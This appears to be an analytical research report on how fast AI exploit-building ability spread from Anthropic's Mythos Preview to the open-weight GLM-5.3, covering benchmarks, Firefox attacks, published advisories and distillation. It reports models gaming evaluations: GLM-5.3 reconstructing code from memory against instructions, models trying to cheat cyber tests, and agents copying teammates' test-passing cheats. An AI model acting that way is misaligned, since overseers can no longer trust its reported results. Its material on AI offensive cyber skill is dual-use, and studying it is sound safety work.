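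Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. On the same assumption, a model would score 56% if it gained full access to memory inside the sandbox every time but never escaped. It would score about the same if it fully exploited 14 of the flaws and only triggered the other 27. The 54.4% therefore shows that GLM-5.3 did much more than cause crashes, but not how many working exploits it built.

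Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, confirmed the improvement. In its evaluation, published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two models share a base model, according to eWeek, and came out 59 days apart, so Z.ai must have added most of the exploit-building skill in further training.

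### Had GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which ranks it only against other open-weight models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview twelve days later. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, describes the finding as showing that the two models are nearly equal, and adds that CAISI's own tests supported it.

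On *ExploitBench*, GLM-5.3 reportedly produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. Ten attempts at each of 41 flaws makes 410, so these are probably shares of attempts (12% and 14%), not shares of flaws. Fifty successes could come from as few as five easy flaws. The difference of six is well within what chance would produce, so the two models are level on this count.

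The count for Mythos Preview is oddly low, though. In May it exploited 18 of 41 flaws with three attempts at each, so at least 18 of its 123 attempts (15%) succeeded. The later test may have had a smaller budget or a stricter definition of success. The 50 and the 56 can still be compared with each other if both models faced the same conditions, but neither is comparable with the 18 of 41.

A second benchmark, ExploitGym, is less favourable to GLM-5.3. It contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller open-source programs. The model is given an input that already triggers the flaw, and the standard version turns some defences off. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. eWeek reports Z.ai's figures as 130 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 247 for Mythos 5, with six hours per task.

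If Z.ai counted successes in the same way, GLM-5.3 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview (130 against 157) despite having three times as long. Hours are a poor measure of effort, because how much a model can do in an hour depends on how fast the provider runs it. Lee and Brumley point out that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Even so, a model that had fully caught up would probably not do worse with the extra time. But GLM-5.3's total is far closer to Mythos Preview's than to the 15 tasks solved by the best Claude model of February.

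Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3. Its analysis also contrasts GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with Claude's. A large lead in April makes the decision to withhold Mythos Preview look wise, and a rapid catch-up by a freely downloadable rival strengthens the case for restricting such models. Both would tend to make the spread look fast. Z.ai has its own reason to publish high scores, although it also published two results on which Mythos 5 was far ahead. The two companies' figures alone would be weak evidence, but the Japanese evaluation and Epoch AI's Firefox experiments don't depend on them.

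### Six releases of Firefox

Epoch AI's test came closest to a real attack. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and had it attack the version of Firefox that users were still running. It had to build a web page that stole a file from anyone who opened it in Firefox, even if they clicked on nothing. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

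GLM-5.3's attacks cost about $1,000 per version, less than one of Mythos Preview's Windows takeovers. The prices aren't directly comparable, because Mythos Preview worked on one known flaw at a time with a simple harness, while GLM-5.3's attacks drew on the researchers' much more expensive preparation.

In one respect, GLM-5.3 did more than Mythos Preview had done in the June study, because it had to defeat the whole browser and not just the JavaScript engine. In one attempt, it could soon read and change memory inside the browser but still could not reach the file. It worked through crashes and dead ends, adding stages until the attack succeeded.

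All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the second, unpublished flaw as well as on a published fix, which makes the result harder to interpret as a test of how quickly a model can exploit published fixes. The six successes are also not independent evidence, because once GLM-5.3 had found a way past Firefox's outer defences, it could reuse the same flaw until Mozilla fixed it. Mozilla did so on 27 October, in Firefox 159.0, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder. It is unknown how often GLM-5.3 could find another such flaw.

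The second flaw, however, supports the case that exploit building had spread to GLM-5.3. The model found an unknown flaw and fitted it into an incomplete attack, which is closer to what made Mythos Preview alarming in April than working from a fix would have been.

Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Le Fil IA reports an apparently opposite result from Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The most likely explanation is that the two attempts had different targets within Chrome. An exploit for V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, and a model that starts from a known V8 flaw has a much easier task than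 one that must get from a web page to the user's files in a current release. If the $20.40 attack was a V8 exploit of this kind, the two results are compatible.

The failure is also weak evidence of how far behind GLM-5.3 was, because there is no closed-model result to compare it with. Xiao and colleagues did not test Chrome, and Epoch AI reports no run of Mythos Preview in its own set-up.

### Memory and cheating

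A model can score well on a test of old flaws by remembering them. Irregular found signs of something similar in GLM-5.3, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory. In some runs this code gave it an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already worked out. A model that knows the original program can find an inserted flaw by noticing what has changed, which takes much less skill than finding it by analysis.

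This broke no rules. In separate tests, however, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular explicitly told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, and every model that AISI tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat.

Remembering the original code would help a model less on *ExploitBench* than on the inserted-flaw test, which measures finding flaws, because *ExploitBench* gives the model the fix. Remembering a published exploit could help a great deal. *ExploitBench* uses real flaws that have been public for some time, and when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the benchmark and the full records of the public models' attempts had been online for three months. Some of GLM-5.3's gain could therefore come from familiarity rather than from having learned to build exploits. The grading would catch a model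 that faked its result, but not one that recalled a working method.

This objection applies much less to Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Z.ai had finished GLM-5.3 by late August, before Mozilla published most, and probably all, of the fixes that the model used. The second flaw was not public. GLM-5.3's training data could have included a lot about how Firefox works and how people have attacked it, which any human expert would also know, but it could not have included these exploits.

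In Irregular's tests of complete attacks, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind closed models. Pogorelec reports that in the three multi-stage scenarios GLM-5.3 finished, it moved from one compromised program to internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. Closed models had begun to show the same progress with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The ability to write exploits seems to have spread faster than the ability to run an attack through a network, at least from these closed models to GLM-5.3.

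### The delay in days

The delay between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 depends on which events mark its start and end. On 14 August, Axios reported a two-week hold on the GLM-5.3 weights, which would put their release on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, and Ament and colleagues also date the release to August.

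| End of the delay | From announcement of Mythos Preview (7 April) | From *ExploitBench* results (15 May) | From Anthropic's N-day study (8 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 (14 August) | 129 | 91 | 67 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights (about 28 August) | 143 | 105 | 81 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment (17 September) | 163 | 125 | 101 |
| Anthropic publishes its analysis (29 September) | 175 | 137 | 113 |
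| Epoch AI publishes its Firefox results (30 October) | 206 | 168 | 144 |

The first column is the most useful, because the ability existed by 7 April whether or not anyone had measured it well. The other two would matter if Z.ai had needed the published results to start work, but nothing suggests that it did. Even the first column omits the time each model spent in its developer's laboratory, so the delay between the two laboratories could be longer or shorter than the one between the two announcements.

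The last three rows overstate the delay. GLM-5.3 did not change between 28 August and 30 October, and the difference between those rows is the time testers took to design, run and write up their experiments. An attacker who downloaded the model on the first day could have started similar work immediately. Epoch AI provides the best evidence of what the model can do, but its date is the least useful for judging when the model could first do it.

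Kimi K3 came out on day 100 and completed no exploits on *ExploitBench*. Measured by release dates, the first open-weight model with this ability therefore arrived after day 100 and no later than day 129. The lower limit is somewhat uncertain because UK AISI / CAISI called their assessment preliminary, and a model that succeeds on 7% of such flaws would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all 41. But a success rate that low would not count as the ability Mythos Preview had shown.

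For attackers, 143 days is the more relevant figure because, until Z.ai published the weights, it gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

This was faster than Anthropic expected. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 98 days later, a little over half the shortest time they predicted. The ExploitGym results suggest that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, which would make the prediction less wrong. But in its own September analysis, Anthropic treated models at that level as already widely available.

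### A skill without its methods

GLM-5.3 does not seem to have acquired this ability by copying Mythos Preview's exploits. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and *ExploitBench* published full records only for the publicly available models. Copied exploits would also have been little use, because GLM-5.3 attacked versions of Firefox that did not exist in April, through fixes that Mozilla wrote later, so it had to build new exploits.

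The capability that spread was therefore a general one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's exploit-building score more than doubled even though Z.ai had not set out to improve it. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and the model apparently learned to exploit them as well. This fits AISI's suggestion that offensive skill can emerge as a by-product of other training. The result doesn't rule out some help from stronger models' outputs, and every other developer had at least learned from Anthropic's announcement that a language model could do this work.

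The 129 and 143 days are closer to a capability lag, because they measure how long a weaker system took to get a similar kind of result on similar kinds of target. The case does not give a strict reproduction lag. The best candidate for measuring one is the V8 exploit plan that Seunghyun Lee had dropped as too complicated, but no published result shows whether GLM-5.3 can carry out that plan.

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time GLM-5.3 came out, and Anthropic had worked with Mozilla on Firefox. GLM-5.3 still found an unpublished flaw in Firefox that it could use to complete its attacks.

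## Does a published account let a weaker model repeat the attack?

A published account makes it much easier for a weaker model to find a flaw, but only somewhat easier to build a working attack. In most experiments, telling a model about a flaw multiplied its success rate by 1.5 to 3, and the model still failed on more than half of the tasks. The benefit depends on how much the account reveals and whether the model can already carry out the steps the account leaves out.

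### What an account gives away

Public information about an attack ranges from a bare announcement to a working program. From least to most revealing, the main kinds are:

| What becomes public | What an attacker learns | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| News that an attack is possible | The effort can pay off | Find the flaw and build the whole attack |
| Advisory (a short notice about a flaw) | The affected component and the type of flaw | Locate the faulty code, trigger the flaw and exploit it |
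| Patch (the code change that fixes the flaw) | Which lines were faulty | Trigger the flaw and exploit it |
| Technical write-up | Why the flaw occurs and which method exploits it | Turn the method into a working program |
| Full transcript of a model's attack | Every command and result, including the dead ends | Adapt the work to a new target |
| Finished exploit | Everything needed against certain versions | Deliver it to machines that lack the fix |

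The order is not strict, since a vague write-up can reveal less than a small patch. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws in open-source software, the median program had 387,491 lines of code and the median patch changed seven. Anyone who reads such a patch can ignore all but about one line in 55,000. The benchmark's descriptions of the flaws, which resemble advisories, have a median length of 24 words but usually give the flaw's type, cause and rough location.

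### Experiments with descriptions and hints

Researchers can measure how much such information helps by giving a model the same task with and without it. In an early experiment of this kind, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 15 disclosed flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them with the public description and only one without it. GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models exploited none, even with the description.

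Later experiments found smaller effects. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three harnesses on 40 web applications with critical flaws. The best success rate was 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one, although the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best rate with a description. One harness did better without the description. Without it, the model was free to attack whatever looked easiest, and it sometimes found a simpler way in than the one described.

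*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on a newer version of the same benchmark. With a single attempt at each task, their average success rate was 15% without a description and 19% with one. With 16 attempts, the rates were 17% and 31%. Extra attempts helped much more with a description, presumably because without one the models kept missing the same flaws. Over 16 attempts, even the weakest model with a description (27.5%) beat the strongest without one (20%), so information can outweigh a difference in skill, at least between models as close as these.

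*CyberGym* tests models with four levels of information. At the first level, the model gets only the source code. The second level adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a record of where the program crashes, and the fourth adds the patch. GPT-4.1 triggered the right flaw in 3.5% of cases with the code alone and in about 9.4% with a description. The crash record and the patch raised its success rate further. But a description does not help much with building a complicated input. Models succeeded only about 10% of the time on flaws whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and these flaws make up nearly two-thirds of the benchmark.

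Published *CyberGym* scores normally come from the level that gives the model a description of the flaw. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls this the most realistic of the four levels, because the higher ones give away part of the solution. Z.ai's high score for GLM-5.3 therefore probably measures how often the model can trigger a flaw that someone has already found and described. It is weak evidence of how often GLM-5.3 would find the flaw unaided.

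The type of hint also matters. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws when it had only the application's address, and 33.0% when it also knew which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each one had. Knowing the right page helped most of the systems substantially, by up to 22 percentage points. Also knowing the type of flaw added less, and not consistently. This makes sense because much of GPT-5.5's trouble was in reaching the flaws. It found 35% of those two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

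DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro exploited 8.2% of the flaws in that test without hints, about half the rate of the closed model GPT-5.5. If hints doubled V4-Pro's success rate, as they did GPT-5.5's, V4-Pro with hints would roughly match GPT-5.5 without them. An advisory that names the vulnerable page could then make up for the difference between the two models on this task.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that start from a foothold and spread through a company network. Given only an entry point, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7% of the targets. Adding a map of the network helped several systems only a little, because they still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to get from one to the next. When given both the map and specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 46.3%.

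The results so far are:

| Test | Model | Success with less information | Success with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench* | GPT-4o, best harness | 13% | 25% |
| *CVE-Bench*, newer version, 16 attempts | Average of four open-weight models | 17% | 31% |
| *CyberGym* | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| *AgentCyberRange*, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 16% | 33% |
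| *AgentCyberRange*, company networks | GPT-5.5 | 32% | 46% |

These experiments probably understate the value of a public account, because even the models that were not given a description knew that the target had a flaw. An attacker facing ordinary software does not know that, so the experiments don't measure how much it helps to learn that a flaw exists.

However, most of these tasks are easier than building a browser exploit. On *ExploitBench*, Kimi K3 completed no exploits, even though it had a description and the patch for every flaw. It lacked the skill to turn a flaw into control of the program, and neither an advisory nor a patch explains how to do that.

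### The dispute over small models

Within two days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, had shown small, cheap models the relevant code for several of the flaws in the announcement. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an outsider take full control of a machine. One of the models uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

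The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained it completely. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that skill at security is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. On this view, a company's advantage comes from the system that picks out code for the model to examine and checks the results. Cheap models could then make up for weaker reasoning by examining all the code.

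*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay summarising the sceptics' arguments, reports that commentators including Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus cited the test. The essay objects that the models got very detailed help, including which code to read and hints about what to look for. Commenters in an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, similarly objected that Mythos Preview had searched whole programs, and that choosing the right few lines out of a million may be most of the work. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a search without help, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the code down in much the same way.

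The critics also asked about false alarms, since a model that calls every piece of code vulnerable would have recognised all the flaws too. One critic, Chase Brower, gave a small model the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

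An error rate like that would make searching a large program impractical. In a program with 10,000 functions, only one of them faulty, a model that flags two-thirds of the sound functions would raise nearly 6,700 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks much like the faulty one and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to find something. But even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version, which is promising but weak evidence. A model that was wrong half the time would still pass three runs in a row one time in eight.

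Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found some support for each side. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, which mostly measures exploit building, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on them.

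The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, although curl may have had few left to find. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages at this stage are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Its skill at building exploits probably explains part of this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

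AISLE's test is much better evidence about repeating an attack than about discovering one. AISLE chose the code it showed the models, which is a strong objection to the claim that small models could have found these flaws themselves. This matters much less once a flaw is public, because a good advisory or patch gives an attacker roughly the same help. False alarms also matter less, because the attacker already knows that the flaw exists. After publication, even a very cheap model can probably recognise and explain a simple flaw.

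None of the models AISLE tested produced a working exploit, because they had no tools and ran no code. They did reason well about which general methods might work on FreeBSD, after AISLE told them which protections were missing. But Mythos Preview's attack needed a clever way around a limit on its size, and none of the models found the same solution when AISLE described the problem. Several suggested other solutions, which AISLE did not test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which covers AISLE's work and a second report, notes that both leave open the possibility that Mythos Preview is better at building usable exploits.

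### Known gaps and new breaks

A new exploit does not always require a new technique. Modern software has protections that make flaws harder to exploit, but most of these protections have gaps that specialists already know about. An attacker can reuse a known gap or invent a new way to defeat the protection in general. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan writes that human attackers rarely invent such general methods, and describes experiments from January 2026 that show how far models can get by reusing known gaps.

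Heelan had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 try to exploit a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most successes took less than an hour, and a full attempt with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest scenario in just over three hours for about $50, or about $150 including the other attempts running alongside it.

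Nobody had published an exploit for the flaw, so the agents had no finished attack to copy. They combined known gaps into sequences that were new because the flaw was new, but none of their exploits broke a protection in a generally new way. Heelan had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario written down, but suspects that professionals may know it and have not published it.

For exploits of this kind, one more write-up may add little. Models' training text probably already describes the known gaps, and strong models differ from weak ones in their skill at combining those gaps under new constraints. A write-up should help more when the technique itself is new, because combining published methods may not produce it. The V8 plan that Seunghyun Lee abandoned is an intermediate case, because experts had thought of it but never published it.

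QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, as Heelan points out, so the success rates do not carry over to browsers. But the experiments help explain when a vague account is enough. An agent that works on its own copy of a program can try every reading of a hint and check automatically whether the exploit works. Inside a real company's network, a single wrong guess can alert the defenders and end the attack. An account of moving through a network is therefore likely to be less useful to a weak model than an equally detailed account of exploiting a program.

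### Transcripts and written lessons

A full transcript reveals more than a write-up because it shows each decision a model made and what happened next. An agent's developer can also condense experience into "skills", which are written instructions that the agent loads when a task needs them. Either could pass know-how from a strong model to a weak one without any training. Nobody appears to have published a direct hacking test in which a weaker model receives a stronger one's transcripts or skills and then attempts similar attacks. Such a test could use the records that *ExploitBench* has published.

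The closest evidence, from Fan and colleagues, suggests that general lessons don't reliably help. They tested a method called ACE, in which agents build up a shared playbook of written advice as they work through different targets. They ran it with four models on four sets of tasks. In nine of the 16 combinations, agents with the playbook solved fewer tasks in four attempts than a basic agent without it. On simulated break-ins, using a playbook raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 23% to 36% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's from 50% to 36%.

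Advice about one target worked better. When the researchers kept a separate playbook for each target and let Kimi K2.5 revise it over 16 rounds, the model's success rate on hacking puzzles rose from 34% to 43%. Part of that gain must come from the extra attempts, because Kimi K2.5 reached 40% in 16 attempts without a playbook. On the simulated break-ins, it reached 55% with the separate playbooks and 61% in 16 attempts without them.

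These playbooks are a poor substitute for a stronger model's transcripts, because the agents wrote the advice themselves and could not record a method they had never found. Still, the results suggest that hacking know-how is hard to write down in a form that helps with the next target. *CyberEvolver* likewise argues that each target needs its own tools and reasoning, even when the type of flaw is the same. Training can have a much larger effect than written advice has had so far. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that further training raised one open-weight model's *CyberGym* score from 9.8% to 51.3%.

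### Copying a teammate

Agents that work in teams often see each other's work, so a method that one agent finds can reach the others without anyone publishing it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could report the faulty test or break the rules by writing code that gave the answer the test expected. A shared file showed them what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

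Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Two small open-weight models, with about 8 billion parameters each, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea spread without agents copying the text.

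It is hard to tell whether the agents cheated because they had learned a method or because they had received permission. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. When they saw no cheat but read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Permission therefore seems to have mattered more than the method. But the method probably mattered too, because 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw.

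Cheating carried over to new problems much more in a continuing conversation than through written notes. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is some reason to expect a full transcript to pass on more than a summary, although the notes may have left out the approval that made cheating seem acceptable. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

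The study is only a loose analogy for the spread of attack techniques. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one type of task. More importantly, the cheat was easy enough that any of these agents could probably have written it once they decided to. The experiments therefore mostly measure willingness, whereas a weak model that tries to repeat a browser exploit usually lacks the ability. Vaid cites another 2026 study, in which Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They warned that a model may fail to copy a cheat because the cheat is too difficult for it. Vaid's teams also usually consisted of copies of the same model. A test closer to a real attack would put one strong model in a team of weaker ones and measure how many of them could repeat its exploit on a different target.

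## Does training on a stronger model's outputs pass the skill on?

Training on a stronger model's outputs passes on hacking skill. In two experiments from 2025, training on a few hundred to a few thousand transcripts raised an open-weight model's success rate on hacking puzzles by about half. US companies and officials say that Chinese developers have copied American models this way on a vast scale. But copying is probably not the main reason that GLM-5.3 could build exploits four months after Claude Mythos Preview. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, and developers can now train the same kind of skill through automated practice.

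### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many tasks and records its output. When the teacher answers a simple question, the output is the answer, and when it works as an agent, the output is a transcript of every command and result. The developer then discards the failed attempts and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time.

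Let *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ be the tokens the teacher wrote in one transcript, and let *c*ₜ be everything before token *y*ₜ, including the task and the results of earlier commands. A student with parameters θ assigns each of the teacher's tokens a probability *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ). Training adjusts θ to maximize the sum of log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ) over all the teacher's tokens in all the transcripts.

Raising a token's probability from 10% to 50% adds 1.6 to the sum of log probabilities that training maximizes, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 0.04. Training therefore changes the student most where the student would have acted differently from the teacher. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not its parameters, so any customer of a closed model can try this.

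Long agent tasks are harder to copy than single answers because each command changes what the student sees next. If the student has a 2% chance each turn of making a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has a 55% chance of making at least one over 40 turns. It may then face a situation that no transcript covers, and a good teacher makes few mistakes, so its transcripts contain few examples of how to recover. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains agents to gain full control of Linux machines, gives this as a reason to follow imitation with a second stage of training. It also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's style without its ability.

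### Practice without a teacher

The second stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. *Minerva* (2026) uses a common version of this method to train models that analyse cyber threats. The model tries each task several times, and a program scores every attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

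The size of each change depends on the score's distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, their scores don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will succeed at least once in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to 5%, the share of groups with a success rises to 34%. A developer can therefore use distillation to get a model to the point where practice works, and practice can then make it better than the teacher.

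Many hacking tasks suit this method because a program can check the result. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi gave its model a program and a target flaw, then rewarded it for producing an input that triggered the flaw. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples. Xiaomi regards triggering flaws as the foundation for building exploits.

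Checking the answer efficiently and accurately is the difficult part. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, and rewarding the wrong crash would train the wrong behaviour. One common check accepts an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the fixed one. It can reject a correct answer if the fix was incomplete, or accept a wrong one if the two versions differ in other ways. A developer can solve these engineering problems without access to a stronger model.

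### Experiments with hacking transcripts

The best-documented experiments are in *Cyber-Zero*, by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Amazon and Monash University. They started with 6,188 write-ups of how people had solved hacking puzzles. Many of the puzzles no longer ran, so the researchers had one copy of DeepSeek's V3 model play the hacker while another, which had the write-up and could give small hints, imitated the computer. The researchers kept only transcripts that ended with the right answer and passed several other checks.

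After training on the remaining 9,464 transcripts, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 33.4% of 323 other puzzles, up from 22.0%. Its score rose from 66% to 82% on high-school-level puzzles, from 5% to 14% on university-level ones, and from 5% to 18% on professional-level ones. Some of this skill must have come from the people who wrote the solutions, since DeepSeek's model had those solutions to help it produce the transcripts.

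In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then had V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempt 658 puzzles that actually ran. The two models solved 274, and the researchers kept at most two transcripts per puzzle so that easy ones would not dominate. Training on 486 transcripts raised Qwen3-32B to 31.9%, nearly the same gain as in *Cyber-Zero* with about a twentieth of the data. Feedback from running puzzles may help more than a larger number of simulated attempts, although the two training sets also differed in their puzzles and teacher models.

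Here too, adding human write-ups to the prompt helped the teachers, raising the average number of puzzles solved across six models from 168 to 217. The researchers removed the write-ups before training the student on the successful attempts. Information from published accounts can therefore reach a weaker model through its training data, even when the model would struggle to use those accounts itself.

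In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on a stronger teacher. They inserted 1,034 flaws into open-source programs and trained models from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family to repair them. Each student learned either from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini or from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The largest student was that same Gemma model, so with Gemma as the teacher it learned from its own successful attempts.

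The main results for students of about 30 billion parameters are:

| Experiment | Transcripts | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero*, puzzles | 9,464 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| *CTF-Dojo*, puzzles | 486 | 30.3% and 24.5% | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| *CyberForge*, repairs, taught by GPT-5.4-mini | 1,194 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| *CyberForge*, repairs, taught by itself | 880 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 64.7% |

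The large Gemma student gained 14.7 points when trained on the stronger teacher's transcripts and 6.7 when trained on its own successes, so almost half of the gain did not require a better model. The smaller students stayed far behind their teachers. The smallest rose only from 6.0% to 9.3% with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, and did slightly better with Gemma's transcripts. Training on a small data set can even lower a student's score, as it did for the 12-billion-parameter student, which fell from 8.7% to 3.6% after training on 220 transcripts.

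These results were for repairs, but a later experiment found a large gain on an offensive task. *CyberFactory* (2026) used verified transcripts to train OpenAegis, which triggered 58.1% of the flaws in *CyberGym* within an hour each, compared with 29.6% for its base model, Qwen 3.5. The teacher model had followed a written procedure for analysing flaws, but OpenAegis did not need the procedure after training. Training may therefore pass on methods that models often fail to use when given them only in a prompt.

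OpenAegis also beat GLM-5.2, which scored 43.3% under the same time limit. But GLM-5.2 reached 77.2% in Z.ai's own test, which had no time limit. The result shows that distillation can make a model faster at a known kind of task, but not that OpenAegis is better than GLM-5.2 overall.

None of these experiments tested whether a student model could learn to build a complete browser exploit or take over a network like AISI's range The Last Ones. The two puzzle studies dropped every transcript longer than 32,768 tokens, while AISI allows 100 million tokens for one attempt on its range. Imitation may well work on longer attacks, but success on short puzzles is weak evidence that it does.

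### The allegations of copying

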